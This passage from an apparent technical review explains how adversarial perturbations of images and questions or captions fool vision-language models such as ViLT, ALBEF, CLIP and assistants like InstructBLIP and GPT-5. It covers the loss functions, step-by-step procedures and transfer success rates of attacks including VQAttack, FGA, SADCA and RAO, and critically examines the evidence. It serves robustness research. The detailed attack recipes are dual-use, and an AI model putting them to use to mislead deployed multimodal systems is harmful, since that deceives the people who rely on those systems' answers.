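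where $M$ is the total number of iterations and $|W|$ is the number of informative words, meaning those that are left after removing common ones such as "how" and "of". "How many slices of pizza are there?" has three informative words: "many", "slices" and "pizza". With $M = 40$, the expression in brackets is $40/4 = 10$, so the text can change at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. In their own experiments, Yin and colleagues used $M = 20$, which would give steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. Without the "+ 1", a question with a single informative word could change only at the last step, too late for the image to adapt to the new wording. At the other extreme, a question with ten informative words and $M = 20$ could change at every step.

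A joint update goes like this:

1. Add a third sum to the feature loss, for the layers of the text encoder, and take another step on the image with the combined loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the same loss for each informative word's embedding, and add it to the embedding. The result is a point in embedding space where a more harmful word would be, though usually no word is exactly there.
3. Take the replacements that BERT proposed for each word before the attack began, and rank them by how close their embeddings are to those points.
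4. Try the replacements in order. Keep one only if the new question's similarity to the original exceeds 0.95, measured as the cosine between their sentence embeddings from a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.
5. Continue until every informative word has a replacement or the candidates run out.

The similarity limit is the only limit on the text, so the attack may replace several words, while the retrieval experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues allowed only one. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. "What is on the left of the plate?" and "What is on the right of the plate?" are nearly the same sentence, but a person would answer them differently.

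### How often VQAttack worked

The experiments used ViLT, ALBEF, TCL and two sizes of VLMo, all from 2021 or 2022, so the results are now history. Each pre-trained model served in turn as the surrogate, and the targets were the versions fine-tuned for VQA. Yin and colleagues selected 6,000 questions from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA that all the targets answered correctly, and set the image budget at 16/255. These are the success rates on VQAv2, with the surrogate's own fine-tuned version in the second column:

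| Surrogate | Own VQA version (%) | ViLT (%) | ALBEF (%) | TCL (%) | VLMo-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.00 | – | 30.36 | 27.96 | 25.72 |
| ALBEF | 75.16 | 21.60 | – | 61.32 | 42.32 |
| TCL | 76.46 | 21.80 | 58.42 | – | 47.48 |
| VLMo-Base | 75.04 | 18.70 | 48.06 | 43.62 | – |
| VLMo-Large | 61.60 | 13.08 | 37.48 | 32.96 | 33.78 |

The attack succeeded on 61.60% to 79.00% of the VQAv2 questions and 48.70% to 66.20% of the TextVQA questions when the target was a fine-tuned version of the surrogate. Fine-tuning all the weights on a new task thus left the attack mostly effective. This is consistent with Malik and colleagues' later finding that attacks on multimodal assistants transferred mainly between related vision encoders.

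The success rate was much lower on the other models. It averaged 22.49% with ViLT as the surrogate, 34.23% with TCL, 31.88% with ALBEF, 29.33% with VLMo-Base and 25.51% with VLMo-Large, across both datasets and all four targets. Attacks transferred most often between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same architecture. ViLT was the hardest target, and Yin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from it to its different structure and pre-training.

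The table omits VLMo-Large as a target because some of its VQAv2 results look like a copying error. The paper compares seven attacks on that model, and for six of them, including VQAttack (25.98%), the results with ViLT as the surrogate match those with ALBEF to two decimal places. Omitting the 25.98% figure changes the two averages only slightly, to 22.0% for ViLT and 32.7% for ALBEF.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more robust, because attacks generated from VLMo-Large succeeded less often than those generated from VLMo-Base. That comparison measures how well each model works as a surrogate, not how well it resists attack. Two other results support the conclusion better. In the white-box-like column, VLMo-Large failed less often than VLMo-Base (61.60% against 75.04%), and on TextVQA, attacks from ViLT, ALBEF and TCL all fooled VLMo-Large less often. VLMo-Large has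 about three times as many parameters as VLMo-Base, but the evidence covers only these two models.

VQAttack beat the six older attacks in every pairing. The strongest competitor was usually SSP, which disturbs intermediate features of the image and does not change the question. From TCL to ALBEF, VQAttack reached 58.42%, SSP 38.26% and Co-Attack 33.24%. VQAttack ran for 20 iterations, while the image attacks and Co-Attack ran for 40, because VQAttack takes at least two steps per iteration. This made the amount of computation similar, but VQAttack had more information because it also used the correct answers.

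The rates probably overstate how often the answers were wrong, because any answer missing from the crowdworkers' list counted as a success, and the list can omit sensible answers. Yin and colleagues had checked this for VLATTACK by showing people 650 of ViLT's answers after the attack, with the original images and questions. The majority verdict was "definitely wrong" for 287 answers (44%) and "definitely correct" for 307, whereas the automatic success rate for that attack on ViLT was 78.05%. They did not report such a check for VQAttack.

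### Which parts of VQAttack matter

In the main ablation, Yin and colleagues attacked VLMo-Base using TCL as the source model, adding one part of the method at a time. Disturbing only the image encoder's features was least effective. Also disturbing the multimodal encoder's features brought what they call a significant improvement. Adding the masked-answer loss, and then joint updates of the image and question, raised success further each time.

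A second ablation, with VLMo-Base as the surrogate and ViLT and TCL as targets, gave the same order except on ViLT with TextVQA, where the masked-answer loss slightly lowered success. Yin and colleagues suggest that ViLT and VLMo-Base learned to fill in words too differently, because ViLT trained on that task from the beginning, while VLMo-Base trained its image and text parts separately first. If so, the masked-answer loss can overfit to how one surrogate fills in words.

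The ablation doesn't fully isolate the value of the correct answer. The masked-answer loss adds a step on the image in every iteration, and some of the gain could come from that extra step. A cleaner test would keep the step but hide a random word of the statement instead of the answer.

### Training a surrogate to match answers

In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a surrogate for the attack, so that its joint embedding of an image and question would lie close to the embedding of the answer. The attack then moves these two embeddings apart rather than lowering the answer's score. They presented the method at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR.

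The surrogate has two parts. A twelve-layer transformer much like ViLT turns the image and question into one vector, $r_{iq}$. A text encoder similar to BERT turns the answer into another, $r_a$, after a language model has expanded the answer into a sentence. Training uses a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(r_{iq},\, r_a)}}{e^{\cos(r_{iq},\, r_a)} + \sum_k e^{\cos(r_{iq},\, r'_{a,k})} + \sum_k e^{\cos(r'_{iq,k},\, r_a)}}$$

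The vectors marked with a prime come from other examples in the same training batch. The training works like CLIP's, except that the image's side also includes the question, so the vector for the pizza photograph and its question should end up close to the vector for "There are 8 slices of pizza".

The attack then minimises $\cos(r_{iq}, r_a)$, with the answer held fixed. On the image, it runs PGD with a budget of 8/255. On the question, it doesn't try out replacement words one by one as BERT-Attack does, but makes the choice of words continuous:

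1. Give every position in the question a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The position of "slices" might have 0.7 for "slices", 0.2 for "pieces" and 0.1 for "boxes".
2. Draw from these probabilities with a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which returns a weighted mixture of word embeddings, so that gradients can pass through it.
3. Compute the cosine with the answer's embedding, and add one penalty for unnatural language and another for drifting from the original meaning.
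4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, and repeat.
5. At the end, draw an actual question from the probabilities.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues call the attack coordinated because the same loss is used to change both inputs at every step. After training, the surrogate stays the same for every target, and the attack uses no feedback from the targets.

On 1,000 VQA questions that all the target models had answered correctly, the attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on ViLT, 91.0% on BLIP and 80.43% on GIT, a model with one image encoder and one text decoder. VQAttack never exceeded 22% when it used another model to attack ViLT, even with twice the pixel budget.

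Factors other than a better attack could explain such a large gap. Ramesh Babu and colleagues aim to change the answer, and only the two penalties limit how much they alter the question. If the altered question has a different correct answer, like the one about boxes of pizza, a target that answers it correctly still counts as fooled. They give no results for the altered image with the original question, which would show whether this explains the gap. The surrogate also starts from the same kind of ImageNet-trained weights that Kim and colleagues used to start ViLT, so the test on ViLT may be closer to grey-box than it looks.

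The comparisons with older attacks are weak too. The figures for ViLT and BLIP are identical to those in the VLATTACK paper, which used different surrogates and let its own attack query the target. The two older results listed for GIT, 51.16% for Co-Attack and 78.82% for VLATTACK, are that paper's results for a different model, OFA, so the claimed advantage on GIT is unsupported. It is also unclear which model the BLIP row refers to, because the text calls the target InstructBLIP, a later assistant built on the BLIP line. The 94.3% and 91.0% are poor evidence of how often an altered image alone would mislead a VQA system, even if they are accurate rates of changed answers.

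### What the correct answer adds, and who would have it

VQAttack and the coordinated attack both require the correct answer. An attacker who chooses the photograph and the question can easily supply it. In the pizza example, they can count to get the answer, eight. They won't have ten crowdworkers' answers, but they can write down the one or two most likely ones.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't know the question, as when they post an altered photograph online and other people later ask an assistant about it. The attacker then has no answer to hide in a statement and no question to reword. The DeBias-Attack of Yu and colleagues assumes an attacker who has neither labels nor any output from the target, but who still has a caption that matches the image.

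In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the questions. Their main target was InstructBLIP, which has a module called a Q-former between its vision encoder and its language model. The Q-former reads the question and extracts image features relevant to it. QAVA draws random questions unrelated to the image from VQAv2, and alters the image to change the Q-former's output for those questions as much as possible. The loss function doesn't involve a correct answer.

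They tested it on 32 images with 50 questions each, at a budget of 8/255 and with full access to the model. InstructBLIP scored 78.00 on the original images. The scores after the attacks were:

| What the attack disturbed | Questions used in the attack | VQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The 50 test questions | 42.41 |
| Final output | 25 random questions | 54.53 |
| Q-former's output | The 50 test questions | 44.41 |
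| Q-former's output | 10 random questions | 44.85 |

Knowing the questions made the attack 12 points stronger when it targeted the assistant's final output, but less than half a point stronger when it targeted the features. The best attack with full knowledge was only 2.4 points stronger than QAVA with ten irrelevant questions. Differences of a point or two are unreliable with only 32 images, but the attacker evidently can do most of the damage without knowing the answer. The images also had some effect on LLaVA, which uses a different vision encoder, lowering its score from 78.32 to about 65 when momentum and image augmentation were added to the attack.

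These results agree with the finding of Arakelyan and colleagues that a loss on features alone can match one that uses class labels. Neither study tested VQAttack's setting, in which the surrogate has no VQA training and the target may come from another family of models. In that setting, the masked-answer loss usually helped. An attacker who doesn't know the answer might get much of that benefit by using the surrogate to fill in the masked answer for the original photograph and treating its first guess as correct, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

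## How do attacks pull an image and its text apart inside the model?

Most vision-language pre-trained models compute how well an image and a text match, and an attacker can target this computation without knowing the question or its answer. The attacker alters the image, its caption or both until their embeddings are far apart, and hopes that the changes also cause errors in other models and other tasks.

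Almost all the evidence comes from image-text retrieval. Unless another task is named, the success rates below are for finding a caption for an image on Flickr30K.

### Two meanings of "semantic consistency"

Researchers use the phrase "semantic consistency" in two senses. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that people understand two inputs the same way, as when they see the same thing in a photograph and a copy with a little added noise. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses it to mean the agreement between an image and a text inside the model. An attack has to preserve what people understand while destroying the agreement inside the model.

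For images, the pixel budget keeps the meaning the same to people. Text attacks are usually limited to replacing one word, and Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier attacks limited the number of new words but not their meaning. One exception is VQAttack, which requires a minimum similarity between the old and new questions. Another is VLP-attack, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) present in *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. Its loss includes separate penalties for unnatural text and for drifting from the original meaning.

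If an attack has no limit on how much it can change a caption's meaning, the altered caption may no longer describe the photograph. A benchmark then counts a correct response as a successful attack, as with the question about boxes of pizza.

### Feature deviation

The simplest objective doesn't involve any text. It moves the embedding of the altered image $x'$ away from that of the clean image $x$, by maximising

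$$L_{dev} = -E(x') \cdot E(x)$$

where $E$ is the image encoder. Zheng and colleagues call this feature deviation. The attack by Zhang and colleagues that section 1 described is of this kind.

Feature deviation moves an image's embedding away from its clean position without setting a target for it to move toward. The embedding can therefore move far and still be closer to the image's own caption than to any other, in which case retrieval still works.

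### Co-Attack: making two perturbations add up

Changes to the image and the text can also cancel each other out. Zhang and colleagues give an example from visual entailment, the task of judging whether a text follows from an image, contradicts it or does neither. Altering the image alone changed ALBEF's prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also altered the text, without taking the image into account, the attack failed.

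Changes to the image and text can partly cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose that altering the text moves ALBEF's joint embedding by (1, 0) and altering the image moves it by (−0.8, 0.6). Each move has length 1, but their sum, (0.2, 0.6), has length only 0.63. If altering the image had instead moved the embedding by (0.8, 0.6), the sum would have been (1.8, 0.6), with length 1.90. Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the two moves for separate attacks and found values from 0 to 180 degrees.

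Their Co-Attack alters the text first, because word choices are hard to steer, and then fits the image to the altered text $t'$. For a fused model with joint embedding $M$, it maximises

$$D\big(M(x', t'),\, M(x, t')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(M(x', t'),\, M(x, t)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\alpha$ is 3. The term on the left measures what the image adds once the text has changed. The term on the right measures how far the altered pair has moved from the original pair, so it is small when the two changes cancel. With this loss, most of the angles were below 90 degrees.

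CLIP has no joint embedding. For CLIP, Co-Attack moves the altered image away from both the clean image and the altered text:

$$D\big(E(x'),\, E(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(x'),\, T(t')\big)$$

where $T$ is the text encoder.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with full access to the models. These are the success rates on visual entailment, for attacks aimed at the model's final output:

| Model | Image only (%) | Both, separately (%) | Co-Attack (%) |
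|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |

Adding an uncoordinated text change to the image attack made it six or seven points weaker. Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, was only two to four points stronger than altering the image alone. Uncoordinated changes do not always weaken an attack, however. When Zhang and colleagues targeted embeddings instead of the output, altering both inputs separately worked better than altering just one in every comparison.

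### Feature guidance: away from the right text and towards a wrong one

The Feature Guidance Attack (FGA) of Zheng and colleagues gives the image embedding somewhere to go. It starts with a set of texts, some of which match the image, and uses their embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_m$ as guiding vectors. If $Y$ is the set of the $n$ matching texts, the attack maximises

$$L_{gui} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in Y} \log \frac{\exp(E(x') \cdot w_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(E(x') \cdot w_j)}$$

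The fraction is the probability that contrastive training raises for true pairs, except that it omits the scaling factor $\tau$. FGA reverses CLIP's training objective by lowering this probability, and it changes the image's pixels instead of the model's weights.

The gradient with respect to the image embedding shows where the image goes:

$$\frac{\partial L_{gui}}{\partial E(x')} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in Y} w_i + \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k\, w_k$$

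Here $p_k$ is the probability that the surrogate currently gives to text $k$. The sum over $Y$ pushes the image away from all its matching texts equally, while the sum over $k$ pulls it towards every text in proportion to $p_k$. The pull is therefore much stronger towards a wrong text that is already close than towards a distant one.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. The pizza photograph is at (0.9, 0.44), and there are three captions:

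| Caption | Embedding | Dot product with the image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pizza cut into eight slices" (correct) | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| "A pizza cut into six slices" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| "A dog on a beach" | (−1, 0) | −0.90 | 0.08 |

The guidance gradient is

$$-(1, 0) + 0.46\,(1, 0) + 0.46\,(0.6, 0.8) + 0.08\,(-1, 0) \approx (-0.34,\ 0.37)$$

which points away from the correct caption and towards the one about six slices. Moving the embedding by half this gradient takes it to (0.73, 0.625). The dot product with the correct caption falls to 0.73 and the one with the six-slice caption rises to 0.94, so the model now picks the wrong caption.

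The feature deviation gradient is (−0.9, −0.44), which points from the image's embedding toward the origin. Half a step moves the embedding to (0.45, 0.22), which halves its length but keeps its direction, so the correct caption still ranks first. In a model that compares embeddings by their angle, as CLIP does, the similarity scores would not change.

Real attacks change pixels, and the encoder determines how the embedding can move in response. Feature deviation therefore turns the embedding in practice, but the loss doesn't affect which text it turns towards.

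The difference was large when Zheng and colleagues had full access to the model. They used CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs by matching them with sentences like "A photo of a dog". CLIP's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 15.3% under feature deviation and to 0.004% under feature guidance. On Flickr30K, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81.5% of clean images, 25.6% of images attacked with feature deviation and none of those attacked with feature guidance using the dataset's captions.

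The attacker doesn't have to know the captions for this to work. Zheng and colleagues also built guiding texts from ImageNet's thousand class names, such as "There is a dog in this photo." They pushed each image away from the five texts it matched best, and CLIP's retrieval score fell to 11.5%. That score is higher than with the real captions but less than half the score under feature deviation.

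They also found that on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, CLIP usually assigned the altered image to the class it had ranked second for the clean one. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that they could easily make VQA models give plausible wrong answers, but rarely absurd ones. It could also make an attack less likely to transfer, because the wrong text nearest to the image on the surrogate may not be the nearest on the target.

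### CMI-Attack: using image gradients while changing the text

VLP-attack reversed contrastive training before FGA did, and it changes the image and text at the same time. To do this, it represents the text as word probabilities and samples from them with Gumbel-softmax, as the coordinated attack of Ramesh Babu and colleagues later did. The loss moves the altered pair away from the clean image and caption and their augmented copies, and towards randomly chosen samples. With CLIP as the surrogate, the attack fooled ALBEF 35.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for SGA and 20.9% for Co-Attack in the same tests.

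Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*, kept the usual order of text first and image second, but passed information from one stage to the other. Their CMI-Attack works like this:

1. Look up substitutes for the chosen word in GloVe, a table of word embeddings, and keep those above a minimum similarity. If the word isn't in GloVe, ask a masked language model instead.
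2. Use the substitute that moves the caption's embedding furthest from the image's.
3. With the altered caption in place, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and store it.
4. Attack the original image with PGD and momentum, starting from the stored gradient instead of from zero.

With a pixel budget of 2/255 and one replaced word, CMI-Attack transferred from ALBEF to TCL 62.17% of the time, compared with 45.42% for SGA and 49.00% for SGA with momentum. From ALBEF to the transformer version of CLIP, the rates were 41.84%, 33.38% and 33.99%, respectively.

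Fu and colleagues credit the interaction between image and text, but their ablation gives most of the credit to the choice of words. The table averages the success rates for finding captions and finding images, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| Version | TCL (%) | CLIP (transformer) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 51.38 | 41.96 |
| Stored image gradient only | 54.10 | 42.54 |
| GloVe substitutes only | 62.19 | 47.33 |
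| Both | 65.91 | 48.00 |

In CMI-Attack, the modalities interact through the stored gradient, which added about three points on TCL and less than one on CLIP. The GloVe substitutes added about eleven points on TCL and five or six on CLIP.

GloVe substitutes may transfer so well because many of them don't mean the same thing as the words they replace. GloVe gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "left" and "right" or "red" and "blue". Fu and colleagues instead say that attacking embeddings takes better account of the image's influence on the text. That explanation is less simple, and GloVe's embeddings come from text alone. The attack also uses the image to choose among the substitutes wherever they come from.

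Another of their tests supports this explanation. They replaced GloVe with WordNet, a dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms, and the success rate fell from 61.75% to 30.66% on TCL and from 41.10% to 12.39% on CLIP. WordNet may also have offered fewer substitutes, which could explain some of the decline. Still, with drops this large, part of the original attack's success probably came from captions that no longer described their images.

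### SADCA: alternating updates with contrasting samples

SADCA, the attack of Li and colleagues from March 2026, alternates between text and image several times. It also uses wrong texts and wrong images as destinations. For an image with captions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and mismatched captions $n_1, \dots, n_K$, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(E(x'),\, T(t_m)\big) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(E(x'),\, T(n_k)\big)$$

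with $K = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. A Flickr30K image has five captions, so the push away from them has a total weight of 5 and the pull towards the mismatched captions has a total weight of 4. FGA weights each wrong text by how close it is, but SADCA weights them all equally.

The full procedure is:

1. Alter a copy of the clean image so that it matches its captions *better* than the original does. This copy serves as a reference, with less of the detail that the captions don't mention.
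2. Draw 20 mismatched images and 20 mismatched captions at random.
3. In each caption, replace the word that most reduces the match with the current altered image and the reference copy, while increasing the match with the mismatched images.
4. Take ten steps on the image, away from both the clean and altered captions and towards the mismatched ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been five rounds.

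Li and colleagues argue that attacks with only one or two exchanges between image and text keep pushing in a fixed direction. In SADCA, each new caption changes the direction in which the image is pushed, and each new image changes which word is best to replace.

They tested SADCA at a budget of 8/255, four times that of the CMI-Attack tests. Since SADCA takes 50 image steps and augments its inputs, they also gave 50 steps and a standard image augmentation to SA-AET, the strongest older attack in their comparison:

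| Surrogate → target | SA-AET (%) | SA-AET, strengthened (%) | SADCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 96.42 | 99.58 | 98.52 |
| ALBEF → CLIP (transformer) | 55.58 | 75.71 | 81.10 |
| CLIP (transformer) → ALBEF | 36.60 | 79.04 | 87.07 |
| CLIP (convolutional) → ALBEF | 23.98 | 38.69 | 49.43 |

SADCA led ordinary SA-AET by 25.5 points when attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP, but giving SA-AET the extra steps and augmentation removed 20 of those points. SADCA still led by five to eleven points on transfers between unlike models. In the ablation, replacing the alternating updates with a fixed exchange of the same length lowered success, so the alternation seems to contribute.

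Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the mismatched samples, which is relevant to the concern about FGA's use of the nearest wrong text. With the convolutional version of CLIP as the surrogate, attacks on ALBEF succeeded 45.15% of the time with random samples, 44.00% with the samples most similar to the original and 41.81% with the least similar. They think the most similar samples lead to overfitting because the attack concentrates on one boundary that happens to be nearby in the surrogate. The gap of about one point between random and most similar samples is weak evidence for that, though random samples also did better on TCL and the other CLIP model. The least similar samples did worst on all three targets.

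### RAO: a wider search for words and directions

BERT-Attack first chooses the most important word and then looks for a substitute. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* that the most important word may not be the best one to replace. In "A pizza on a wooden table", hiding "pizza" would probably change the embedding most. But if the best available substitute is "pie", replacing "pizza" achieves little, and replacing "table" might do more damage.

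RAO, an attack from November 2026, tries substitutes for every word in the caption and keeps only the best one. The candidates come from counter-fitted word embeddings, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. This should avoid GloVe's worst neighbours, although RAO accepts any word with a cosine similarity above 0.4.

RAO scores each candidate caption $\tilde{t}$ against the whole image and against five overlapping crops $r_1, \dots, r_5$, four from the corners and one from the centre:

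$$L_{GL}(x, \tilde{t}) = -S(x, \tilde{t}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} S(r_k, \tilde{t})$$

$S$ is the cosine similarity between image and text. Shen and colleagues call the comparison with the whole image global alignment and the comparison with the crops local alignment. Suppose the first candidate has a similarity of 0.20 to the whole image and an average of 0.24 to the crops, while the second has 0.21 and 0.18. If RAO used only the whole image, it would choose the first candidate. The combined scores are −0.44 and −0.39, so RAO chooses the second, whose score is higher because it matches the crops much less well.

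When altering the image, RAO pushes it away from its clean and altered captions and towards the altered captions of other images. In each iteration, it mixes past and present gradients with random weights to produce ten other points. It keeps the points where the loss is better than for the unaltered image, computes a signed step at each of them and at the current point, and adds up the steps. One iteration can therefore use up to eleven signed steps, whereas PGD uses one.

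Shen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this search reduces interactions between different parts of the perturbation, which earlier work had linked to poor transfer. The simplified version averages past perturbations and leaves out the sign, the clipping, the selection of points and the summing of steps, so the proof supports few conclusions about the attack they ran.

The experimental results are stronger. These are success rates at a budget of 2/255 with one replaced word. The row for CMI-Attack comes from Fu and colleagues and the others from Shen and colleagues:

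| Attack | ALBEF → ALBEF (%) | ALBEF → TCL (%) | ALBEF → CLIP (transformer) (%) | CLIP (transformer) → ALBEF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 80.24 | 15.13 | 23.98 | 9.91 |
| SGA | 97.72 | 46.01 | 33.43 | 12.41 |
| CMI-Attack | 97.08 | 62.17 | 41.84 | 18.67 |
| SimVLA | 94.79 | 63.65 | 52.52 | 22.00 |
| SADCA | 99.27 | 56.80 | 47.73 | 26.90 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 99.79 | 73.02 | 52.15 | 25.13 |
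| RAO | 99.69 | 74.71 | 62.33 | 32.01 |

RAO transferred best in all 24 combinations of surrogate, target and retrieval direction that Shen and colleagues tested. Its average success rate on other models ranged from 47.48% to 71.05% depending on the surrogate, five to eight points above the best competitor. SADCA looks weaker here than in its own paper, mainly because the budget was smaller. Transfer from CLIP to ALBEF is still hard, and even RAO fails about two-thirds of the time.

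The ablation used the transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the target:

| Version of RAO | Success on TCL (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 33.83 |
| Text only | 20.13 |
| Text only, without the crops | 18.65 |
| Image only | 13.91 |
| Image only, without the search over directions | 11.59 |

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, BERT-Attack alone reached 11.80% between these two models, so the wider word search seems to add about seven points. The comparison with crops added only one and a half points. The rates for text alone and image alone add up to 34.04%, almost exactly the rate of the full attack, so the two perturbations did little to cancel or reinforce each other in this pairing.

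### Do elaborate losses mostly fit the surrogate?

Ren and colleagues object that complicated objectives tend to raise success on the surrogate more than on the target. They tried two contrastive losses, circle loss and triplet loss, and found that these mainly helped on the surrogate, with little or no gain in transfer.

They then looked at SGA, which alters the text, then the image, and then the text again. The last stage replaces a word in the clean caption, using the altered image to choose the replacement. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this stage strengthened the attack on the surrogate itself, lowering the average similarity between image and text from −0.083 to −0.093. But it reduced the success rate on the transformer version of CLIP from 35.71% to 32.39%. Their own attack, SimVLA, omits this stage.

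FGA's large advantage over deviation with full access to the model similarly mostly disappeared in transfer. Zheng and colleagues combined FGA with a text attack and SGA's image resizing, and compared the result with SGA itself. With TCL as the surrogate, feature guidance raised success on TCL from 98.21% to 99.16%, but success on ALBEF fell from 49.64% to 44.84%. With ALBEF as the surrogate, success on TCL rose slightly, from 45.84% to 46.89%.

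Co-Attack is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it beat separate attacks on ALBEF but transferred less well to TCL. On the transformer version of CLIP, it reached 23.60%, compared with 31.17% for separate attacks. When Ren and colleagues reran both attacks, the results were almost equal on all three models: 69.86% and 69.45% on ALBEF, 18.65% and 18.55% on TCL, and 29.57% and 29.82% on CLIP. The apparent harm from coordination may therefore have come from the implementation.

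RAO is the best evidence that a more elaborate attack doesn't have to overfit to its surrogate. It is at least as elaborate as the attacks that Ren and colleagues criticise, and it transfers better than SimVLA to every target. Success on the surrogate is also a poor way to detect overfitting, because most recent attacks exceed 95% there. SimVLA has a lower success rate on ALBEF than SGA but transfers far better, while RAO and HQA-VLAttack have high success rates on ALBEF and also transfer well.

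The objection is stronger for the individual loss terms. CMI-Attack's stored gradient, SADCA's choice of mismatched samples and RAO's comparison with crops each changed attack success by less than four points. Most of the gain came from better word substitutes, wider searches and augmentation. The gain from word substitutes is the least certain, because none of these papers reports asking people whether the altered captions still described the images. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people notice RAO's text changes more easily than its image changes.

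### What happens when the text is a question

CMI-Attack, VLP-attack, SADCA and RAO have results on retrieval and on tasks such as captioning and visual grounding, but not on a VQA dataset. FGA has VQA results, but only with full access to the fine-tuned model. In that test, altering the image lowered ALBEF's accuracy on VQAv2 from about 76% to 49%. The guiding vectors were the output weights for the 3,128 possible answers, so the loss was an ordinary classification loss.

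The SADCA experiment closest to VQA was a yes-or-no test of multimodal assistants. Li and colleagues used ALBEF to make adversarial images and captions, then asked each assistant whether the image showed what the caption described. GPT-5 failed on 23.88% of the clean pairs and 78.61% of the altered ones. But the question contained the altered caption, so the test sometimes counted a correct "no" as a failure.

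Captioning gives clearer evidence, because the model receives only the altered image. RAO's images, made on ALBEF at 2/255, lowered the captioning model BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.02 to 104.58, and SADCA's images lowered it to 104.30. The damage to the image therefore also affects a model that generates text, but BLIP's captions still had much in common with the human ones.

It is hard to predict from this how many answers would change. A caption describes what is in the picture, while a question usually leaves out the detail it asks about. "How many slices of pizza are there?" fits a photograph of six slices as well as one of eight. Moving the photograph away from this question may make the pizza harder to recognise without changing the model's count, and moving it away from a caption may damage details nobody asks about.

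An attacker who knows the answer could use FGA's loss to avoid this problem, though none of these studies tried it. The matching text could be "There are eight slices of pizza", and the wrong texts could be the same sentence with other numbers. The gradient would then push the image along the only difference between the texts, the number that decides the answer.

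## What do data augmentation and momentum add?

An attacker can often make an adversarial image transfer better by averaging the gradients that PGD follows, without changing the loss. Data augmentation averages them over several versions of the input, such as the pizza photograph at five different sizes. Momentum averages them over successive steps of the attack. Both ideas come from attacks on image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues compare them to using more varied data and a better optimiser, the two usual ways of making a trained model generalise.

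As before, success rates are for finding a caption for an image on Flickr30K unless another task is named. The text attacks replace one word.

### Why averaging helps

With augmentation, each PGD step uses the mean gradient over $N$ transformed copies of the current image:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(A_k(x_t),\, q),\, y\big)$$

where $A_k$ is a transformation such as resizing. The attack transforms only these temporary copies, so the image that the attacker finally submits is never resized or cropped.

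Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is +1 for every copy, plus normally distributed noise that varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 2. PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A single gradient has the right sign 69% of the time, and the mean of five independent gradients has it 87% of the time. Gradients from five sizes of one photograph are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

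Averaging over the copies improves transfer only if the part that all copies share is also more likely to be shared with the target. That seems reasonable, since both models have learned to recognise a pizza at many sizes. But averaging can't remove a bias that the surrogate has on every copy, which is the kind that Yu and colleagues tried to subtract.

Resizing also weakens fine perturbations more than coarse ones. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixel values by +2, −2, +2 and −2. Halving the image's size merges neighbouring values, so these changes largely cancel, whereas four changes of +2 survive. Attacks that average over sizes therefore rely less on very fine patterns. This matters because models take inputs of different sizes. Lu and colleagues, for example, had to shrink images made on ALBEF from 384 to 224 pixels a side before giving them to CLIP.

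### The momentum update

The standard method is MI-FGSM, which, as Tao, Dai and colleagues recount in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS conference in 2017. It keeps a running sum $m$ of past gradients and follows the sign of that sum:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

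The sum starts at zero. The factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at $\mu = 1$ they all keep their full weight. Dividing each gradient by $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, the sum of its absolute values, stops an unusually large gradient from dominating the rest.

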